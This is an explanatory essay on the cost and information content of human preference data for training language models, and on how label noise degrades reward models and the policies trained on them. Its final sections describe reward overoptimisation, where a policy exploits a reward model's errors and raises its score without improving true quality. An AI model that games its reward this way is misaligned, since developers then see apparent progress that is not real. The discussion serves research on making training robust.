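Mercor's revenue gives an idea of how much developers buy. Financial documents seen by The Information (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*) put its gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

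In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (November 2026), Foody, who runs Mercor, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and said its network had more than five million experts. Far fewer are working at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. At $90 an hour, that is an hour and a half's work, so a high advertised rate doesn't necessarily mean a high income.

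The trade depends on a handful of buyers who can leave quickly. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, rival developers moved their work elsewhere because they no longer saw Scale as neutral. Appen, an older vendor, earned 80% of its revenue from five clients, and its market value fell from $4.3 billion in 2020 to under $130 million. Buyers also face risks. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

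These revenues cover much more than preference comparisons. Vendors also sell example solutions, new prompts, rubrics (lists of specific criteria for checking a response) and simulated workplaces in which a model can practise. No leading developer publishes how many comparisons it buys. The datasets whose sizes are known are fairly small. InstructGPT used rankings for 33,000 prompts, and the training set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, contains about 161,000 comparisons. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

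### How many bits are in a comparison?

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A developer with no idea which of two responses is better lacks exactly one bit, and an infallible annotator would supply all of it. A fallible annotator leaves some doubt behind. If the annotator errs at random with probability e, the remaining doubt is the binary entropy

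H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e),

and the label supplies at most 1 − H(e) bits. At an error rate of 18%, H is 0.68, so the label supplies 0.32 bits. The table applies the formula to several error rates. The agreement rates assume, as in the formula for accuracy above, that annotators are equally able and make independent errors. The last column prices a bit when each label costs $150.

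| Error rate | Agreement between two such annotators | Most information per label | Cost per bit at $150 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit | $150 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.53 bits | $280 |
| 18% | 70% | 0.32 bits | $470 |
| 25% | 63% | 0.19 bits | $790 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.12 bits | $1,260 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.03 bits | $5,200 |

The information in a label falls much faster than the annotator's accuracy. An annotator who is right three times out of four supplies less than a fifth of a bit per label, and one who is guessing supplies none. This is a reason to pay for expertise. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 10% nearly triples the information in each label, so a developer could pay almost three times as much per label and get the same information for the money. If a general annotator can only guess at a question of tax law, even a $600 judgement from a lawyer is better value.

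Many labels provide less information than these limits allow because the developer already has some idea of the answer. Suppose the reward model is 90% sure that response A is better, and that 90% is the right level of confidence. A label from an annotator with an 18% error rate then adds only 0.12 bits on average, because it usually confirms the model's prediction. Some methods reduce the number of labels needed by choosing comparisons whose answers are less predictable.

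But comparisons that are hard to predict are often hard for people to judge. Agreement among OpenAI's researchers fell from about 80% to about 65% when both summaries of a Reddit post came from the same trained policy. By the agreement formula, those rates imply error rates of about 11% and 23%, so each label carried at most 0.49 and 0.23 bits respectively. Developers need comparisons between the current model's own responses, and here such comparisons supplied about half as much information per label.

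Even whole datasets contain little information by this measure. At a 25% error rate, the 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF hold at most about 30,000 bits, or just under 4 kilobytes, which is about the size of 650 words of plain text. Perfect labels would hold only 20 kilobytes. This can still change a model's behaviour because the model has already learned from its training text what polite, evasive, helpful and rude answers look like, so the labels mostly have to indicate which of these to produce. They are a poor way to teach a model something it does not know, such as the details of a new medical procedure.

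### What an expert could add in ten more minutes

Suppose a developer spends $150 to have a lawyer compare two forty-page memos about a merger. She takes an hour and prefers memo A. If lawyers make the wrong choice 18% of the time on such memos, her answer gives the developer 0.32 bits of information about which memo is better. She also noticed that memo B relies on a repealed statute, but the label records only that she chose A.

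Almost all of the $150 paid for reading. For another $25, she could spend ten more minutes marking the page with the mistake and explaining it. Identifying one page out of forty conveys up to log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, which is more than sixteen times the information in her original choice. A fifty-word explanation contains perhaps 250 bits, based on Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English, although much of that is about her wording rather than the memo.

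She could also correct the mistake. The developer would then have two versions of memo B that differ only in the passage about the statute, so a model trained to prefer the corrected version would have fewer irrelevant differences to learn from. Memos A and B also differed in length, tone and layout, and the label didn't show whether any of those was the reason for her choice.

Ratings and rankings convey less information than their formats suggest. A choice on an eight-point scale conveys at most 3 bits, and a score from 0 to 100 at most 6.7, but people don't use these scales precisely enough to reach those limits. Repeated ratings in PRISM suggest that only differences of about 15 points or more may be meaningful. If so, a 100-point scale has about seven usable levels and conveys at most 2.8 bits. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons but conveys at most log₂(9!),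 or 18.5 bits, because some of the comparisons follow from others.

Developers have kept using bare comparisons partly because comparisons are easy to train on. A choice can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, but someone must first turn a written comment, such as a paragraph about a repealed statute, into a number or an example. Lambert describes written feedback and feedback on individual words as richer signals that are more complicated to collect. Both have received less attention than comparisons.

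Rubrics are one way to turn an expert's reasons into scores. One question in a medical benchmark from OpenAI is about an unresponsive neighbour. A model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. Verdicts on all 19 criteria could convey up to 19 bits about a response. In practice they convey fewer, because a response that mentions CPR probably mentions the pulse too.

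People who write rubrics told The Verge that refining one often takes ten hours or more. Ten hours would cost the developer $1,500 at the rates used above. But a rubric can be reused, whereas a comparison describes only one pair of responses. If an AI evaluator applies a $1,500 rubric to a thousand responses, the expert's work costs $1.50 per response. People in the industry say developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. At $1,500 each, 100,000 rubrics would cost $150 million.

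### Is human data a bottleneck for progress?

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data will cost more than compute if current trends continue. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total reported computing cost of training six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

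The computing total covers only the final training runs. Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes that it excludes data-centre construction and the research before a final run. That research includes experiments to decide what to train and how, which use a great deal of computing. The labelling total includes everything the vendors sold, including Scale's work on self-driving cars and sales to companies that made none of the six models. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote $870 million for Scale in 2024, while the research firm SemiAnalysis puts it above $1.4 billion.

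Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure looks like an average of individual companies' growth rates. It can't be the growth of the whole market, because Scale's $870 million and the $1 billion or more that Surge reportedly earned in 2024 would then imply that the industry took in only about $21 million the year before. Zhu and Kang attribute the increase largely to Mercor, which started from almost nothing, and do not expect such growth to continue.

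Zhu and Kang also give two case studies, both of which assume that human labels cost $100 per sample. Training MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 samples. Human labels for those samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 to label. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that MiniMax might have obtained its data from another model, so the $14 million is not an estimate of what MiniMax spent.

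In total, however, MiniMax and Anthropic appear to have spent more on research computing than on outside data in 2025. Epoch AI calculates from MiniMax's stock-market filing that the company spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the first nine months of the year. The $500,000 for M1 is less than half a percent of that. MiniMax spent only $86 million on everything besides computing and staff, so outside data cannot have cost as much as research computing. The same holds for Anthropic in 2025, though the figures are less certain. It spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.9 billion on staff, data and all other costs except serving customers.

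Human data may well have cost more than the final training runs, but it cost much less than all the computing used to develop the models.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that expert data accounts for most of today's AI progress. He debated the point with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the August 2026 episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Greenblatt estimates that if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on experts who make or label individual pieces of data, AI progress would be less than 25% slower, so a year's progress would take under sixteen months.

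Part of Greenblatt's argument is that spending on data is low compared with the cost of researchers and especially of experiments. He also separates the cost of making data from the cost of learning how to make it well. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, improved training through better methods of selecting text, and devising those methods required little understanding of individual documents. He counts such work as research, so his cap would not apply to it.

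He expects AI to take over data production faster than most other work. He thinks practice environments for models have improved mainly because developers used better AI and better research to build them, not because they paid more people. He also thinks most labelling requires sound general judgement rather than knowledge the model lacks. Market prices are some evidence against this last point, since developers would be unlikely to pay $300 an hour for general judgement they could buy for $30. But they may pay that much for only a minority of tasks and use models or cheaper people for the rest.

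Greenblatt also argues that skills carry over from one field to another. He observes that Anthropic does not seem to have hired large numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving at mathematics and cybersecurity. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, instead attributes Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's in mathematics, to dedicated teams that collected data and training tasks for those fields. The two explanations overlap, because a dedicated team could build those tasks with software and few outside experts. Knowing how much Anthropic paid security specialists would help settle this, but neither writer gives a figure.

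Greenblatt personally estimates that capping each developer's spending on human experts at $100 million would slow its progress by at most 25%. This is a bold estimate given how much developers spend. willdepue puts vendors' data sales at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting developers' own efforts. The Verge's sources estimated over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. If five companies account for most of $7 billion, each spends something like $1.4 billion, and the cap would remove over 90% of it.

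### What the newer spending figures add

Figures for 2026 support Greenblatt on how spending on data compares with spending on computing. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on acquiring training data that year. OpenAI's forecast for research computing was about $19 billion, nearly forty times as much. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That figure includes serving customers as well as research, but it still exceeds willdepue's estimate of what the whole industry pays data vendors in a year.

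Greenblatt believes spending on data is growing slowly, but this is less clear. Doubling Mercor's first-half revenue to cover a full year gives 3.4 times its 2025 revenue. But a vendor can grow by taking customers from another, and several of Mercor's competitors lost or gained business after Meta's deal with Scale. willdepue expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. His forecast includes licences for private company records as well as payments to experts, so human judgements may be only a small part of the total even if he is right.

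For individual training tasks, the costs of people and computing are closer. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, and found that a reinforcement learning task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. They cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model on each task. MiniMax's budget, by comparison, comes to less than $4 of computing per sample. Because developers now spend so much more on computing for each task, a badly made one wastes far more than its purchase price, so they have reason to pay for quality even when data is a small part of their budget.

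High-quality work is also hard to buy in large quantities. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were just using a language model. Another founder said revenue was limited by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the quality customers required.

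## What do random labelling errors do to a reward model?

Random labelling errors usually leave a reward model ranking responses in the right order, but they shrink the gaps between its scores and multiply the number of comparisons needed to train it. Because random errors average out, developers who can't get enough careful labels can buy a larger number of careless ones, though this becomes very expensive at high error rates.

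### How flipped labels dilute a preference

Take two responses, A and B, and let P be the share of careful annotators who would prefer A. Now let each label flip with probability e, whatever the responses are. A label ends up favouring A if it started that way and stayed, or if it started the other way and flipped. The share of labels favouring A is therefore

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

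Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½).

Random label flips multiply every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. This factor is one half at an error rate of 25% and zero at 50%.

To find out which response is better, a developer has to determine whether P′ is above or below one half. The vote share in a sample of n labels typically differs from P′ by about 1/(2√n). If flips halve A's lead, this sampling error has to halve too, which takes four times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

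| Error rate | A 90% preference looks like | A 60% preference looks like | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 58% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 56% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 70% | 55% | 4 times |
| 30% | 66% | 54% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 58% | 52% | 25 times |

If people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, about 100 labels are enough to put A's lead two standard errors above zero. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, it takes about 400. The increase is proportionally larger for more lopsided preferences, but those need few labels to begin with.

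The same factor applies to a model trained on many different pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a simplified policy with d adjustable parameters, trained on n comparisons with a loss that corrects for the flips. They proved that its error is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2e)) · √(d/n).

To keep this bound steady as the error rate e rises, the number of labels n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes that the developer knows e and that every label is equally likely to flip.

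The factors for successive rounds of random flipping multiply. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and a researcher flips another 30% at random, the factor is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as for a 40% error rate. Human labels already contain errors, so experiments that add noise to them start partway down the table.

### Order survives, but scale does not

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the response that most careful annotators prefer keeps its majority, but its lead shrinks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two responses is log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the first is preferred. A 25% error rate makes a 90% preference look like 70%, which reduces the gap from 2.20 to 0.85, a loss of 61%. At the same error rate, a 60% preference looks like 55%, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20, a loss of about half.

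At that error rate, no gap between two responses' scores can exceed 1.10, because even a clearly better response loses a quarter of its comparisons. The largest gaps therefore shrink the most, and a disastrous response scores only a little worse than a poor one.

This uneven shrinkage also breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption. If A leads B by 2.2 points and B leads C by 2.2, then A leads C by 4.4. After the flips, the comparisons imply leads of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.07. The first two add up to 1.69, not 1.07, so no set of three scores fits all the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer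 chose to compare.

Random labelling errors can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose response W leads Z by 4.4 points in direct comparisons, while X leads Y by 2 and Y leads Z by 2. W is the best, since X is only 4 points above Z. But if a quarter of the labels are flipped, W appears 1.07 points above Z and X appears 1.60 above it, so the reward model ranks X first. Collecting more labels on the same three pairs would make this wrong ranking more certain.

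How much the lost scale matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that some methods, such as generating several responses and keeping the best, only need the scores to rank responses in the right order. Training a policy with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

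### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the altered data, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

In the paper's experiments, reward models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of held-out comparisons in which a model scored the preferred response higher. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. If its peak accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of that leaves about 55%, where guessing would get 50%. Most other combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%.

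The models' confidence fell more consistently. As the noise increased, the probabilities they gave to the preferred responses moved closer to 50%. Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the predicted outcomes occur. For a model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, this error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. This was partly a real improvement, because the original model's probabilities were too extreme. But a model that gave 50% for every comparison would have no calibration error, as Shen and colleagues note, even though it would be useless.

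Accuracy doesn't show this damage because it depends only on which response scores higher. The reward model's choice counts as correct whether it scores the right response 0.1 points higher or 3 points higher.

Accuracy also changes slowly with the amount of data. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries that doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 points of accuracy. A 30% error rate is equivalent to dividing the dataset by 6.25, or halving it about 2.6 times, so on that estimate it would lower accuracy by only about 3 points. The loss should be larger on datasets where accuracy still rises quickly with more data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, doubling the data added 2.4 to 4.7 points, so the same error rate should lower accuracy by about 6 to 12 points.

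Errors in the test labels hide even more of a reward model's loss of accuracy. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, independently of the reward model's mistakes, a perfect reward model scores only 75%, and a real 10-point drop in accuracy shows up as a 5-point drop.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment on all 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, with reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. Without flipped labels, its accuracy was only about 17 points above chance, so the largest drop removed about a quarter of that margin. Flipping 10% of the labels also changed which response the model scored higher in 11% of the test pairs. Many of these changes must have cancelled out in the accuracy figure, because the model became right on some pairs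 and wrong on others.

The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts that small gaps halve when 25% of labels are flipped, regardless of how much noise the dataset already contained. Wu estimates that the dataset already had 10–15% noise, well below the roughly 25% that the agreement formula gives for Anthropic's data.

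Wu also found that noisy labels made the reward model rely more on length. Random errors weakened the evidence about quality, so a crude preference for length had more influence. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Even a model trained with 50% flipped, which makes the labels random, tended to score longer responses higher.

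*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar decline for reward models trained on graded preferences, which record how strongly an annotator favours a response. It replaced some labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Since a random choice between two responses is right half the time, replacing 50% of the labels is roughly like flipping 25%. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. Accuracy on safety questions was still 88% when half the labels were random, probably because the better response was more obvious.

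### When errors gather on particular items

Real annotators make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. How much this matters depends on whether a comparison is difficult because the responses are equally good or because annotators cannot see a real difference in quality.

Errors between nearly equal responses do little harm. The response wrongly preferred is almost as good as the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula already gives each a near-even chance of being chosen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this kind of noise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close pairs had the most errors. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% favoured the response with the lower true score. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still improved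 with more data, in much the same pattern as models trained on error-free labels.

Errors on hard prompts are more damaging. For example, if one of two long proofs contains a subtle mistake, the correct proof is much better. But if annotators cannot find the mistake, their labels will be split almost evenly between the two proofs, and the reward model will learn only a small difference in reward.

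An average error rate can hide this problem. A 10% error rate spread evenly over a dataset raises the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.6. If the same errors all fall on a quarter of the items, the error rate there is 40%, and those items need 25 times as many labels. If they all fall on a fifth of the items, the rate there is 50%, and no number of labels is enough.

Beyond 50%, the labels teach the wrong order. At a 60% error rate, a response that 90% of careful annotators would prefer wins only 42% of its comparisons. The errors are now systematic, so more labels cannot cure them. Pan and colleagues show how training produces the wrong order. For an item x with error probability ρ(x), the expected loss is

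(1 − ρ(x)) · (loss against the true label) + ρ(x) · (loss against a wrong label).

When there are two possible labels and the error rate ρ(x) exceeds one half, the wrong label has more weight than the correct one, so training pushes the score gap in the wrong direction.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply as the share of item-dependent label flips rose. DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, was among the most sensitive methods, while methods designed for noisy labels were somewhat less sensitive.

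Wu compared errors on easy and hard pairs by reversing the labels on 30% of the pairs in HH-RLHF. Reversing labels on the easiest pairs, those with the largest score gaps, changed the smaller model's ranking on 23% of test pairs, not much more than the 20% for randomly chosen pairs. Reversing labels on the hardest pairs, those with the smallest gaps, changed it on 40%, close to the 44% for a model trained on random labels.

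It is hard to explain why reversing close pairs did more damage than reversing clear-cut ones, because the Bradley-Terry loss is larger for a reversed clear-cut pair. Wu suggests that a reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close pairs. The evidence comes from one dataset and two small models, but it shows that the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm depending on which pairs are reversed.

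### Label the same pair again, or a new one?

A developer with money for more labels can have several people label each pair, or label more pairs with one person each. The formula above helps with this choice, because a label with error rate e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a perfect label.

If an annotator is right 75% of the time, each of their labels is worth 0.25 of an error-free label. A majority vote of three such annotators is right 84% of the time, so the resulting label is worth 0.47. If the three annotators each label a different pair instead, their labels are worth 0.75 in total, about 60% more.

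| Annotator's accuracy | Three votes on one pair | One vote on each of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 1.92 |

The advantage grows with annotator accuracy, because a second opinion adds little when the first is probably right. Even with very poor annotators, it is at least a third. Part of the loss comes from majority voting, which treats a 3–0 vote like a 2–1 vote. Giving unanimous verdicts more weight raises the 0.47 to 0.52, still well below 0.75.

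This comparison assumes that new pairs are free, which is nearly true when a model writes both responses to an existing prompt. Relabelling is better value when new pairs are expensive to produce. Suppose a mathematician who is right 75% of the time charges $150 per comparison, and preparing a new problem with two answers costs another $400. One label on a new pair then costs $550 and is worth 0.25 of a perfect label, or $2,200 per perfect label. Three votes on one pair cost $850 and are worth 0.47 of a perfect label, or about $1,800 per perfect label. At this accuracy, three votes are better value when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as labelling it.

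Relabelling also makes sense for a test set, where each item needs a reliable answer, and for a small sample of training data, to find out how noisy the labels are. It makes labels less accurate on items that most annotators get wrong, so a developer needs different annotators for those items.

### How many comparisons does a reward model need?

The number of comparisons a reward model needs depends mostly on how much the responses have in common. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) summarises earlier results showing that learning separate scores for N unrelated items takes on the order of N · log N comparisons, but only on the order of d · log² N if d features describe the items and the learner chooses which pairs to compare. For a million items and 100 features, these come to about 14 million and 19,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. A reward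 model can score unjudged responses only because they share features with responses that annotators have compared.

Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of a dataset that affect how quickly a reward model learns from it. The first is the margin, or true score gap. The model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so as the error grows, it misorders close pairs first. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the dataset's comparisons determine the differences that matter in the test. If the training comparisons cover only safety, for example, the model learns little about which of two recipes is better.

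Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, using labels from a strong reward model. UltraFeedback's own training data gave the highest accuracy, at 82.2%. SHP, which comes from Reddit, gave 78.4%, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF. SHP had smaller margins than HH-RLHF but more than four times the connectivity. Cleanlab, which finds label errors, had also flagged a larger share of SHP's labels. Either many of those flags were wrong or the benefit of covering the right comparisons outweighed the harm from the extra noise.

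When two responses' scores are far apart, comparisons easily show which is better but give little information about the size of the gap, because the better response almost always wins whether it leads by 3 points or by 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that one response wins. The product is 0.25 for equal responses, 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.0025 for a gap of 6. Chen and colleagues describe a method that collects new comparisons as the policy learns. Its total missed reward over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, so the average loss per round shrinks, but this bound worsens exponentially with the range of possible rewards, partly because large gaps are hard to measure. They also describe a later method that avoids this exponential dependence.

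Even useful comparisons bring diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues proved, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that M comparisons can raise the average true reward by at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because learning from comparisons resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain from choosing the best response closely followed the square root of log M.

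If this pattern holds, random errors reduce reward by less than the loss of effective labels suggests. At a 30% error rate, 300,000 labels are equivalent to about 48,000 clean ones, but √(log M) falls by only 8%. At 40%, they are equivalent to 12,000, and √(log M) falls by 14%. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the pattern with human labels or with a policy trained on the resulting scores.

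## How much does noise harm the model that is trained on it?

Random labelling errors do modest harm to the trained model while fewer than about 30% of labels are wrong, and severe harm once more than 40% are. The damage also grows as the policy is optimised more heavily against an imperfect reward model, because the policy increasingly exploits that model's mistakes. The reward model's score can then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

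### Win rates at different noise rates

Besides estimating human noise, Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how noise affects a trained model. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They generated eight responses to each prompt with it and paired them at random. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled the better response in each pair, and these labels were treated as correct. The team then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained T5-Large on them with DPO. They used the same reward model to measure how often the model's responses after DPO beat those from before it.

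The team tried three kinds of noise. Random noise flipped each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise drew labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so pairs with similar scores had the most errors. Gaussian noise added a normally distributed error to each response's score before the two scores were compared, to imitate labels from a faulty reward model.

When the noise rate was below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's abstract mentions only the larger loss, and others have repeated it without the condition. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites it as showing that "even" a ten-point increase can lead to a loss of tens of points. That is true only when the labels are already close to useless. Typical agreement rates imply that annotators err about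 16% to 25% of the time, a range in which more noise still has a fairly small effect, although their error rate on the hardest items may be much higher.

The formula for a label's value at error rate e, (1 − 2e)², explains most of this shape. Raising noise from 20% to 30% cuts that value by just over half, from 0.36 to 0.16, and raising noise from 40% to 50% cuts it from 0.04 to zero.

All three kinds of noise did about the same harm at the same rate, which is surprising because errors on close pairs should matter less. But at a 45% noise rate on the Reddit summaries, stochastic noise was hardly different from random flipping, because the labels had to be so erratic that a response three points better than its rival won only 59% of the time. At low rates, no kind of noise did enough harm for a difference to be obvious.

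Training still helped at 45% noise, where the model beat its earlier version more than half the time. At 50% noise, where the labels contain no information, its win rate fell below half.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried a stronger KL penalty and more dropout as remedies. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. The stronger penalty generally did not help, and the extra dropout did significant harm.

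Filtering worked better. The filter used score gaps to estimate how clear-cut each pair was and kept only pairs whose better response had more than an 80% chance of being preferred. This discarded over half the data but improved the results at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 99% discarded too much data and made the results worse. However, the score gaps came from the same 11-billion-parameter model that defined the correct labels. Developers have no such model, so a filter used in practice would probably help less.

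The 11-billion-parameter model is also the experiment's main limitation. It was trained on human preference pairs, so it had probably picked up any errors the annotators shared. A noise rate of 0% meant only that the labels agreed perfectly with this model, so they could still be wrong. Because the same model also judged the results, the experiment could not detect harm caused by the model's mistakes.

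Experiments on simulated robots show a similar pattern. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), every preference-based method did worse on four-legged robot tasks as injected noise approached 50%. In the same paper, human labels for a robotic hand task contradicted the task's true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. If the reward is the right standard, training on those labels pushes a model toward the wrong order on average. But the annotators may have valued something that the reward leaves out, as Christiano's contractors did when they preferred a robot that stood upright.

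In RLHF with a separate reward model, noise in the feedback reaches the policy through the reward model's mistakes. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. On a mixed test set, the reward models chose the better response between 46% and 78% of the time. Policies trained with more accurate reward models scored higher on that set, from −8.5 for the worst to −7.5 for the best. On helpfulness alone, though, a reward model with 71% accuracy produced a better policy than one with 80%. The four models differed in more than accuracy, which may explain this exception. Such exceptions can also arise because training searches for new responses that the reward model scores highly, and accuracy on a fixed test set may not reflect its mistakes on those responses.

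### Why optimisation magnifies error

Pan and colleagues argue that policy training amplifies a reward model's errors. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Suppose a model writes 16 goldfish poems whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score for each poem is its true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model would order 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, which is realistic for a model trained on human preferences.

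A perfect scorer would choose a poem with an expected quality of 1.77, the average maximum of 16 standard normal draws. The noisy scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the highest one averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. How much of that is real follows from

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's expected quality is 1.25. The other 1.25 points are error.

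The errors average zero across all 16 poems, but the winner's error tends to be positive because a poem is more likely to win when it has an error in its favor. Generating more poems increases both the winner's quality and its error.

| Responses to choose from | Quality with a perfect scorer | Winner's noisy score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
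| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The noisy scorer needs 100 poems to do as well as a perfect scorer with 16. A developer who watched only the score would also think the improvement was twice as large as it was.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β behaves much the same way. In this example, the best policy raises average quality by 1/β and average error by the same amount. Weakening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.5 doubles both increases.

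### What makes quality fall

In the poem example, the error is independent and normally distributed, so half the apparent gain is real and true quality never falls, however many poems the model writes. In practice, policies do get worse when developers train them too hard, so real errors must differ from those in the example.

Errors in the reward might be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The chance of an error larger than x then shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with such errors a policy can gain an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no real improvement. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

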